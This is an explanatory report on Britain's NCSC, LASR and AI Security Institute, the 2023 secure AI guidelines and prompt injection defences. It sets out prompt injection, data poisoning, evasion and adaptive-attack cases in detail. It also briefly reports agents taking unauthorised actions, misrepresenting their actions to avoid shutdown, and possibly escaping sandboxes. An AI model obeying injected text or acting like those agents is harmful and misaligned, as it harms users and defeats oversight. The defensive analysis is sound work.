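# The UK Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre's Work on AI

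## The British bodies that work on AI security

Three organisations do most of the British state's technical work on the security of artificial intelligence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the government's technical authority on cyber security. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership between government departments, the intelligence agencies, universities and firms. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian research body that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The three cooperate, but they answer to different ministers and don't all mean the same thing by "AI security".

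### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's signals intelligence agency. It intercepts and analyses the communications of foreign states, terrorists and criminals, while MI6 runs spies abroad and MI5 works against threats at home. GCHQ's director answers to the Foreign Secretary, though the agency is not part of the Foreign Office. GCHQ descends from the codebreakers of Bletchley Park. It has also long had the less famous job of protecting British communications from other countries' codebreakers, and the NCSC grew out of that work.

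Until 2016 several offices shared the defensive work, so a company that found an intruder in its network had no obvious single body to contact. CESG, the information security arm of GCHQ, advised government. CERT-UK coordinated the response to attacks, and the Centre for Cyber Assessment analysed threats. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which worked closely with MI5, advised the operators of essential services.

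The government merged all this into one body. The Cabinet Office announced in *New National Cyber Security Centre set to bring UK expertise together* (2016) that the centre would open in London that October and become the country's authoritative voice on information security. Robert Hannigan, then the director of GCHQ, justified the centre by citing the industrial-scale theft of intellectual property from companies and universities, and the everyday nuisance of malware and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). One of the centre's first tasks was to work with the Bank of England on advice for the financial sector. The wider National Cyber Security Strategy of 2016 came with £1.9 billion, and the NCSC (2018) wrote in its annual review that it was at the heart of the strategy.

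The government placed the centre in GCHQ rather than an ordinary department because GCHQ already had many technical specialists and classified intelligence about who was attacking Britain and how. The drawback is that the centre asks companies to confide in it about their breaches, yet it belongs to an intelligence agency that is not covered by the Freedom of Information Act.

The NCSC publishes guidance for everyone from households to the operators of critical systems, and its staff help victims of serious attacks limit the damage and recover. It is not a regulator, so it can't fine a company, order it to fix a flaw or stop it selling a product. Sector regulators, such as Ofgem for gas and electricity, enforce legal cyber security duties, and the NCSC gives technical advice. AI developers therefore do not have to follow the NCSC's guidance on building secure systems.

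In October 2026 the government promised to look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers had not settled the details, and the measures they described were aimed more at essential services than at the companies that train AI models.

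### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

LASR is newer and more loosely organised than the NCSC. Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, announced it on 25 November 2024 at a NATO cyber defence conference in London, with £8.2 million in initial public funding (LASR, 2024). It is unrelated to LASR Labs, a London programme that trains AI safety researchers.

The British bodies that work on AI security are closely linked, as LASR's partner list shows. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) names the Foreign Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), GCHQ, the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Alan Turing Institute, AISI, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, and Plexal, a London innovation company. Because the NCSC and AISI are both partners in LASR, the three are better seen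 as collaborators than as rivals.

It is harder to tell which department is responsible for LASR. The Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office announced it jointly. When an MP asked whether it would be running in time to inform the government's defence review, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty replied that the programme had only just started (Doughty, 2024, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*). A few weeks later, the science minister, Lord Vallance, answered for DSIT when asked about LASR's value to the public and private sectors. Vallance (2025), in an answer with the same title, said his department was working with partners to understand the threat. The Foreign Office has the best claim to be the parent department, but LASR looks more like a shared programme than an agency under one minister.

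### The AI Security Institute

AISI is a government research institute that measures what frontier models can do and how risky that is. It started within DSIT as the AI *Safety* Institute in November 2023, the month Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and has belonged to the Cabinet Office since July 2026. Like the NCSC, it isn't a regulator, and it examines models by agreement with the companies.

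Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other teams in his department would handle bias and freedom of speech, he said. He also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (anyone can download them) or closed (the developer keeps them on its own servers).

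How much this changed is debatable. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Say noted that the announcement followed controversy over signs that the government was losing interest in AI safety, and over Britain's refusal, alongside the United States, to sign a new international agreement on AI. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the team's priorities had not changed.

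Later evidence suggests that Kyle was mostly right about the research. The same statement cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend) and control (containing a model whose aims may be bad) among its research areas. Most researchers meant these subjects when they said "AI safety". Kyle did, however, state publicly that the institute would not work on bias and discrimination.

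On 22 July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved AI strategy, the public sector's adoption of AI and AISI into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also describes a new AI Taskforce there. Vallance, who had answered for LASR at DSIT, became its chair. Documents from before the change still place AISI in DSIT. *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*, by the Institute of Directors, a business association, notes that the NCSC stayed in GCHQ.

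### Three meanings of "AI security"

The AI Security Institute's new name includes the word "security", but its staff mostly study something other than what a cyber security engineer would expect. The phrase "AI security" has at least three meanings.

*Security of AI* means protecting AI systems from attack, theft and manipulation. If a shop uses an AI assistant to read customers' emails and issue refunds, a fraudster can send an email telling the assistant to refund £200, and the assistant may do so because it can't reliably distinguish the shop's instructions from other text it reads. This is called prompt injection. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* uses "AI security" in this sense, to mean defending models,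 applications and the systems around them against hostile people.

*AI for security* is the use of AI to find weaknesses, detect intrusions and defend other systems. A familiar example is bank software that blocks a payment when a customer appears to have logged in from a new country and is emptying the account. A newer use is searching for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or a system that an attacker can use. According to the Cabinet Office, two pilots with frontier AI had helped to identify and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems by October 2026.

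*AI-enabled threat* covers attacks that AI makes cheaper, faster or more effective. A familiar example is the scam email with perfect spelling. Lindy Cameron, who then ran the NCSC, said in a speech at Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, that language models help foreigners with weak English write convincing spear-phishing emails, which target a particular person or organisation (*Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, 2023). The NCSC wrote more generally in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

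One crime can involve all three. A fraudster might use a chatbot to write an email that fools a shop's AI assistant into issuing a refund, and the bank's software might then catch the refund before it is paid. But the three require quite different skills and policies. Filtering scam emails does nothing to stop someone stealing a model, and even a perfectly protected model can still help a paying customer write malware.

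The NCSC works on all three. Cameron's speech set it similar aims: to help organisations that use AI understand the risks, to get the benefits of AI to defenders, and to find out how adversaries use it. She also argued for "secure by design", the principle that security should be built in from the start and suppliers should carry more of the burden. Her reason was that the builders of the 1990s internet gave security little thought and left flaws that attackers still use. The guidelines that the NCSC published later in 2023 apply the principle to the security of AI. The NCSC's main project in AI for security is Cyber Shield, which *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes as a national programme for "agentic" detection, analysis and response. "Agentic" refers to AI agents, systems that take actions through tools with little human direction between steps. The centre's published threat assessments cover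 how adversaries use AI.

LASR concentrates on the security of AI, according to Plexal's definition. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes a wider purpose of detecting, disrupting and deterring threats both "to and from AI", which includes AI-enabled attacks.

AISI works mainly on AI-enabled threats. It typically studies how much a given model would help someone break into a network or make a weapon. Its researchers also work on security of AI when they test a model's safeguards by trying to get it to answer requests it should refuse. Part of AISI's remit fits none of the three meanings, because a model could escape human control without any attacker.

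### Dates and disagreements

The main events up to December 2026 were these:

- **November 2023:** The government sets up the AI Safety Institute. The NCSC publishes guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies in the United States and other countries co-sign.
- **January 2024:** The NCSC publishes an assessment of how AI will affect cyber attacks over the next two years.
- **25 November 2024:** McFadden launches LASR.
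- **January 2025:** DSIT publishes a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI.
- **14 February 2025:** Kyle renames the AI Safety Institute.
- **May 2025:** The NCSC publishes a second assessment, which looks ahead to 2027.
- **July 2026:** The NCSC seeks AI companies as partners for Cyber Shield, as Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, reports.
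- **22 July 2026:** The government breaks up DSIT and moves AISI to the Cabinet Office.
- **12 October 2026:** The government announces that the NCSC and AISI are working on how to respond to incidents that involve AI agents.
- **November 2026:** The NCSC's annual review carries a warning that AI malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

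These bodies agree that AI systems need protection and that attackers will use AI, but they differ over method. The NCSC has relied on advice, which costs little and can reach thousands of organisations at once, but does no good if developers don't change what they do. AISI's researchers test models directly, so their work depends on how much of an AI system they can inspect, given their access, staff, money and legal powers. The NCSC also asks organisations to spend money based on its forecasts, some of which are now old enough to check. People inside the intelligence agencies know things about attackers that outsiders don't, so the public has to decide how far to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence.

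## The 2023 guidelines: AI secured like other software

The NCSC views an AI system as software with some extra weaknesses. Most of the work of securing one is applying what engineers already know about securing software, and the rest is identifying the new weaknesses and designing around them. The NCSC thinks suppliers should do most of this work, since customers can rarely inspect a product well enough to protect themselves.

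There is decent evidence that AI security is mostly ordinary security. In August 2023, the NCSC's Martin R published a blog post, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, describing recent security failures in machine learning that had little to do with AI. In December 2022, for instance, somebody used a trick that programmers had known about for some time, uploading a malicious package to the main public library of Python code under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models. Installation software preferred the public copy to the genuine one, so many developers installing PyTorch also installed code that stole sensitive information from their machines.

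The pattern hadn't changed much by 2026. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, said in an interview for the professional body BCS that most of the recent "AI supply chain attacks" had been very traditional software compromises, in which attackers exploited people's enthusiasm for AI and their poor security habits.

### How the guidelines came about

Cameron had made the case for secure by design in June 2023, and the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November also stressed it. On 27 November the agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The NCSC led the work and developed the text with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and essential services.

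Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the guidelines, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Alan Turing Institute. Several of them make products that the guidelines cover. Meta, which was then releasing some of the best-known models that anyone could download, isn't listed as a contributor.

The document names the NCSC, CISA and 21 partners, a total of 23 agencies from 18 countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The United States has three agencies on the list (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI), Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each, and the other countries have one each. The NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, lists only 22 signatories because it leaves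 out Poland's digital ministry.

China, India and Russia did not sign. China and India had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement on the risks of advanced AI, less than four weeks earlier. The NCSC called the guidelines the first global ones, but they lacked the signature of China, which Cameron had ranked with the United States ahead of Britain in AI. Every member of the G7 group of large economies signed, as did all of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

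The agencies committed themselves to little by signing the guidelines, which are not binding and were published "as is" with a disclaimer of liability. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described them as a curious collection of common-sense suggestions that repeated long-held security precepts. That is a fair description of much of the text, but it is a weak objection if most failures come from ignoring those precepts. It matters more how well the precepts apply to the parts of AI that are new.

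### Who has to do the work

For example, a broadband company might install a helpdesk assistant that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and writes replies. Instead of training the assistant's language model itself, the company would rent it from an AI developer and use it through an API, a connection that lets one program use another.

The agencies would call both companies "providers". They define a provider as any organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. They wrote the guidelines mainly for firms that, like the broadband company, build on someone else's model. The customer who emails about a slow connection is a "user" and has almost no security duties.

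The agencies put most of the burden on the AI developer, which is further up the supply chain than the broadband company. The developer should build in protections where it can and make the most secure setting the default. Where it can't remove a risk, it should tell the broadband company what risk the company is accepting and how to use the model securely. This advice applies to prompt injection, the attack that matters most to a helpdesk assistant and one that no developer knows how to remove.

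### The four stages

The agencies divide the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The main attacks they have in mind that ordinary software doesn't face, or faces in a milder form, are prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and evasion. Each is easiest to understand at the stage where the provider can do most about it, but a careful provider will work against all four at every stage.

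**Secure design.** Before building anything, the provider should ask whether AI is the right tool for the task. It should then model the threats by working out who might attack the system, how, and what would happen if they succeeded. It should also check the security of any outside supplier, limit the actions that the AI can trigger, and apply "least privilege", the old rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs.

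In the helpdesk assistant's threat model, anyone with an email address can write text that the assistant will read, and the assistant can open customer records and send email. A stranger might therefore write an email that makes it send out somebody else's record, an attack called prompt injection. The designer's best defence is to limit what the assistant can do. The lookup tool could return only the record of the customer who is writing, without bank details. Since a sender's address is easy to forge, the company should make customers log in before the assistant opens any record. Refunds and changes of address could go to a member of staff.

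The designer also has to choose a model. A bigger model may write better replies, but the agencies say a simpler, more transparent one can be easier to understand and check. If the assistant only sorts emails into billing, faults and cancellations, the company may not need a large language model.

In the **secure development** stage, the provider should get models, data and software from verified sources, track who can change them, document how it made each model, and be able to restore a known good version after an attack. The agencies also want providers to manage "technical debt", the shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They expect this debt to be high in AI because development is fast.

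The attack here is data poisoning. Suppose the broadband company trains its rented model further on an archive of old emails and staff replies. An attacker who has broken into one staff account adds a few hundred fake exchanges to the archive. In each, a customer quotes the same reference number and the helpdesk hands over account details without an identity check. The model learns the pattern, and the attacker later sends an email quoting the number. A few hundred bad examples could easily go unnoticed in a large archive. Martin R cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who showed that an attacker could feasibly poison extremely large models with access to only a very small part of their training data.

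Good records help the company find out who changed the archive and when. The agencies also recommend cryptographic hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file and that change if anyone alters it. The company can use a hash to check that the model it runs is the one its developer finished training. This check doesn't show whether the training data were clean, so a model that somebody poisoned before the developer calculated the hash will still pass.

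Model files can also contain hidden code, which is an older security problem. Developers often save models in a Python format called Pickle, and opening a Pickle file can run any code inside it. The agencies therefore want providers to treat other people's models as untrusted code, scan them, and open them in an isolated environment.

**Secure deployment.** Once the system is running, the provider has to protect the model itself. An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. An attacker can also ask the model thousands of questions and use the answers to build an imitation. Similar methods can sometimes recover parts of the training data.

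The broadband company doesn't hold the weights of the rented model, so the AI developer has to guard those. But the company adapted the model using its customers' emails. An attacker who can extract training data from the assistant may get names, addresses and complaints, which is a privacy breach even if nobody touches the customer database. The agencies recommend access controls, separate environments for sensitive data, and controls on the query interface that detect attempts to extract confidential information. The company might, for example, limit how many messages one account can send in an hour and investigate any account that keeps reaching the limit.

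Providers should also release a system only after security tests, including red teaming, in which friendly testers attack it, and they should plan for things to go wrong. The broadband company needs someone available at any hour who knows how to switch the assistant off, and the AI developer should supply the logs that show what happened, at no extra charge.

**Secure operation and maintenance.** Under the guidelines, providers at this final stage should log the system's inputs, measure its outputs, install updates securely, and share what they learn with others.

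Logging is the main defence against evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. Suppose the helpdesk assistant also screens attachments for fake identity documents. A fraudster could make tiny changes to a forged driving licence until the software accepts it. The agencies mention inputs that exploit image cropping, resizing and other processing done before the model runs. Even if no single forgery looks suspicious, forty nearly identical licences logged in one afternoon should. Developers can also harden a model at the design stage by training it on altered examples.

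Outputs can also reveal an attack. If the assistant normally opens one record per email and suddenly opens thirty, somebody should investigate. A new version of the rented model may behave differently with the same instructions, so the agencies advise providers to treat a major update like a new version of the system and test it again. They also want developers to give customers early access to updates for testing before the change.

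This advice is sensible, and a good security engineer could have written most of it in 2015. Data poisoning and model theft fit the software approach quite well, because the remedy is to control who can change or copy data and models. Prompt injection fits it much less well.

### Why prompt injection isn't like SQL injection

Security engineers new to prompt injection tend to compare it to SQL injection, an attack they have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a search box can get the database to run it. Attackers have used this to copy or alter whole databases.

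The proper fix is the parameterised query. The website sends the database a query with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then never runs that text as a command, whatever it contains. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, and the programmer can enforce the separation.

That difference doesn't exist inside a language model. When the helpdesk assistant answers an email, its software joins the company's instructions and the customer's email into one text and passes it to the model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), then the one after that. Developers can label the email as untrusted, but the label is just more text. An email that describes a new company procedure for verifying accounts may therefore change what the assistant does, as if the company had written it.

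In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely, as they can SQL injection, because models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. He wanted them to think of a language model instead as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its greater authority for them. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but he argued that they can't fully fix it in a language model, so they have to limit the harm it can do.

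David C already held much the same view in August 2023, when he wrote *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*. He imagined a bank's assistant that reads a customer's transactions. An attacker sends the customer a transaction request with hostile instructions in the reference field. When the customer asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant reads the instructions and sends her money to the attacker. He wrote that prompt injection might be an inherent issue with the technology, and that organisations should be happy with the worst that could happen from anything they allow an assistant to do.

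The argument shows that today's models offer no guarantee, but it doesn't settle how low the failure rate can go. Human helpdesk workers also take in instructions and customers' stories through the same eyes and ears, and some of them fall for fraudsters. Companies manage this risk by training staff and by not letting a new recruit refund £50,000 alone. Better training might similarly make models much harder to fool. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will properly fix the problem, and he calls research on defences vibrant. But an attacker can try a model thousands of times at almost no cost, which is harder to do to a person, so a failure rate that would be acceptable in a human worker may not be acceptable in an AI assistant.

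He therefore advises developers to restrict what the system can do mainly through safeguards in ordinary program code, which does the same thing every time. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A company wouldn't give a stranger access to its internal tools, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have that access either.

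The rule works well when a customer emails the helpdesk assistant. She has a right to see her own record, so the assistant can open only that record while handling her email. If the email contains hostile instructions, the lookup tool can at worst show her something she could already see.

The rule becomes restrictive when a member of staff asks the same assistant to summarise the day's complaints. The employee may have the right to open any record, but the assistant is now reading emails from strangers, so it would have to lose the employee's access while it reads them. It could still write the summary, but it couldn't also look up every customer who complained and offer each a discount, which may be the feature the company bought it for. Kate described this tension between getting value from AI and limiting what it can act on as one of the most challenging problems in AI security.

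David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may not be a good use for language models. He worries that companies will learn this only after being attacked, as happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal.

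### What a 99% filter is worth

Many vendors claim their products can detect and block prompt injection. But an attacker can usually try more than once, so a filter that stops 99% of attacks may still let one through, even though that rate would be excellent for many purposes.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that the filter stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 63%. That chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 99% at 459. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 emails raises it back to about 63%.

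Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending one blocked email a hundred times achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the calculation would give, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

Attackers do much better when they can learn from their earlier attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts a user writes to get a model to break its own rules). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks. The team used adaptive attacks, in which a program or a person tries something, sees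 how well it did, keeps the best attempts and varies them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One of the 12 was Spotlighting, a way of marking parts of the text so that the model can tell which parts to trust. David C mentions Microsoft's work on marking data among the techniques that make injection harder. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, fixed attacks got past Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time. They also tested four filters, and their automated attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The successful texts often looked harmless. One that got past a filter was a short note saying that a company policy for logging calendar changes required deleting a file.

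These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could see the filters' confidence scores, and the team ignored cost because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. But more than 500 people also took part in an online contest, and on a selected set of problems they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The team still thought filters were worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

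Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence of a small language model. The average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than in the 2025 study, though the attacks may have been weaker.

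In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that use websites. Their attack pages showed ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, with a button that led somewhere malicious. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to improve the pop-up. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake login page or downloading the attacker's file. On average, attacks succeeded about 92% of the time, both against agents that saw only screenshots and against agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. These results date from November 2026, so newer models and defences have not eliminated the problem.

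The most encouraging result supports David C's preference for ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study, tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that did not fail was a check in the application's own code, which inspected each reply before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

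Zero in 15,000 is impressive, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb it is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 5,000. The task was also fairly easy for a program, which has the secrets and can search for them. The broadband company could do something similar by comparing every account number in an outgoing email with the recipient's own. An attacker might then try to make the assistant write the digits as words. It is safer to stop the assistant from opening the wrong record.

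Experts seem to agree that permissions for AI agents need work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. Better frameworks for deciding what AI agents may access came third in importance. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations. Still, they found that governments and companies had yet to adopt systematic AI security practices, which reflects poorly on both. It is an open question whether voluntary guidance like the NCSC's, or the code of practice that followed it in 2025, can change that.

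### What the guidelines leave out

The 2023 guidelines don't cover some of the dangers that people worry about most, such as misuse by a paying customer and loss of human control. Both can happen without any attack on the AI system. The agencies address these dangers in a parenthesis, where they put tests for "safety or fairness" outside the guidelines' scope.

On misuse, the agencies ask providers to apply controls against malicious use of their systems, tell users what they may not do, and guard any internal documents about a model's unsafe capabilities. These requests take up a few lines in a document of about twenty pages and come with no method for carrying them out. The document gives even less attention to loss of control.

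The NCSC's defence is that it meant to write about cyber security. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, posted the day the guidelines were published, Claire W described a "specific and in-depth focus" on the subject. She presented the guidelines as a complement to other work, such as the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process and American companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. Kate likewise described safety testing as largely the AI Security Institute's job.

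This is a good but partial answer. An engineer at the broadband company can use a document about securing an assistant, while a chapter on rogue superintelligence wouldn't help her. A short document was also more likely to get 23 agencies to agree.

AI agents have made the boundary harder to keep, however, and the NCSC has already moved it. On 1 May 2026, the NCSC and five other agencies from the Five Eyes countries released joint guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) still states that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", but it covers behaviour that the 2023 guidelines did not cover. For example, an agent tasked with keeping a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart, or an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

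The joint guidance also describes a customer support agent much like the broadband company's, to which the organisation adds another supplier's scheduling tool without properly checking the tool's access. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the agent's old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out a helpdesk assistant that opens customer records on its own, which is stricter than anything in the 2023 text.

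In August 2026 the NCSC went further, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that its interim advice was to run higher-risk agents in sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach), give them short-lived passwords and keys, block their network connections by default, and be able to stop them immediately. The NCSC was still working on formal guidance.

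These measures are familiar from the 2023 guidelines. They work on a misbehaving agent as well as a hijacked one, because a sandbox restricts the program inside it regardless of why the program is trying to delete the logs. The NCSC's approach of treating AI as software is therefore also useful against loss of control, at least while the sandbox holds. The NCSC warned in August that agents could discover weaknesses in their own restrictions and escape.

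Misuse is different because the person misusing the system is allowed to use it. Least privilege, access controls and careful logging will at best help the developer notice misuse afterwards. It matters more whether the model can carry out the harmful request and whether it refuses, and the way to find out is to test it.

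## The Laboratory for AI Security Research: a partnership of state, universities and firms

Developers who follow the 2023 guidelines mostly apply established security practices, which help less with unsolved problems. For example, developers cannot completely prevent prompt injection, and customers cannot prove that a large model downloaded from the internet is free of backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody plants during training and can trigger later. The government set up LASR partly to fund research on problems like these.

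### The founders' case

Most of the people who could solve these problems don't work for the state. Academics have studied attacks on machine learning for years. A Lancaster team that DSIT asked to review the field found more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*. The team still identified five areas that needed more work, including data integrity. Companies run AI systems and see how they fail, so they know things that academics don't. Researchers from AI companies also helped to break the prompt injection defences tested in 2025. GCHQ knows a good deal about who is attacking Britain, but can't share most of it with doctoral students.

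These groups have little reason to cooperate on their own. Universities reward professors for papers, whether or not a hospital or a power company can use them. A company that paid for a good general test for backdoors would help its competitors as much as itself, so companies tend to spend too little on such things. LASR's founders called their model "catalytic" because they thought a small public grant could bring the groups together, and that companies would then add their own money. The launch announcement, reproduced by the defence and aerospace trade body ADS in *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, describes the grant as an initial round that invites further investment. Markson reported that the government wanted industry's money to support future research.

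McFadden argued that the work was urgent. He told the conference that in 2023 the United States had, for the first time, publicly accused a state of using AI in its cyber attacks. North Korea had tried to use AI to write malware faster and to look for security gaps. The example gives good reason to worry about AI-enabled attacks, but better-protected AI models would not have stopped the North Koreans. LASR works mostly on protecting AI systems, so the case for it depends more on how far companies and public services will come to rely on them. Jean Innes, who ran the Alan Turing Institute at the time, made that argument in Plexal's *LASR work commences*, saying that Britain won't get the benefits of AI unless it protects the technology from interference and attack.

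The founders' reasoning is strong except for its last step. A grant can bring people together, but a company that wouldn't pay for shared knowledge before the grant has the same reason not to pay afterwards, since its competitors still benefit. It will pay for things it can use or sell. So if the catalytic model works, most of the private money should go into products, and the public will probably have to keep paying for the theory.

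### The launch, the money and the members

McFadden, in his *speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, announced a laboratory "at the University of Oxford", funded with £8.2 million (£8.22 million in other announcements) from the Integrated Security Fund, which several departments share for national security work. He said little about what the researchers would do. The next day, the trade press article *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) called the official announcement "somewhat vague".

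An MP then asked which department would be responsible. Doughty replied on 11 December 2024 that LASR was "an FCDO-led ISF programme", meaning that the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office formally leads it and the Integrated Security Fund pays for it. He added that the departments had designed it jointly and that the fund was paying "initially", which suggests the government expected from the start that another source of money might take over.

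McFadden's description of the laboratory's location was misleading, because Oxford is one of four organisations with a large part in LASR. Horton (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*, listed the innovation and research partners as Plexal, Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and Queen's University Belfast. When LASR quoted the speech on its website, it cut the words "at the University of Oxford".

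The lists of government members differ too. Markson's list, the longest, includes the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the AI Security Institute. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* omits both but names the Foreign Office, DSIT, the NCSC and GCHQ. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* mentions only the Foreign Office, DSIT and "intelligence agencies". It is more likely that each organisation shortened the list for its own readers than that any member left, since the AI Security Institute still counts LASR among its partners.

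None of these lists includes a company that trains frontier models, which is a bigger gap than any of the discrepancies. LASR's founders said that firms held much of the knowledge, and a few firms that build the largest models hold a lot of the knowledge about AI security. LASR also works with other commercial partners "as appropriate", so it may have unannounced dealings with these developers. But a doctoral student who wants to study how a leading model handles an attack will usually need more access from its developer than a public chat window provides.

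£8.22 million is also a small sum for research. A doctoral student in Britain costs very roughly £100,000 to £150,000 over four years in stipend, fees and research expenses, so ten would take between an eighth and a fifth of the grant. The rest has to cover senior researchers, the other universities' work, the programmes for small firms, and the staff who run the partnership.

### What each partner does

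Oxford trains doctoral students in the security of AI and machine learning, with a first group of ten spread across computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and statistics. David De Roure, a professor at Oxford's e-Research Centre, is the academic director. Involving several departments makes sense because some of the hardest questions about AI models are mathematical, and a physicist may be as useful as a programmer in answering them.

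Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which studies how well countries protect themselves, was to investigate AI supply chains and countries' readiness for attacks as its part in LASR. GCSCC's *AI Cybersecurity* describes a draft "National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric", which a government could use to find weaknesses in its defences and decide what to spend money on. The centre developed the metric in a programme of work with the British government. The paper does not credit LASR, although its subject closely matches the work Oxford said it would do for the laboratory.

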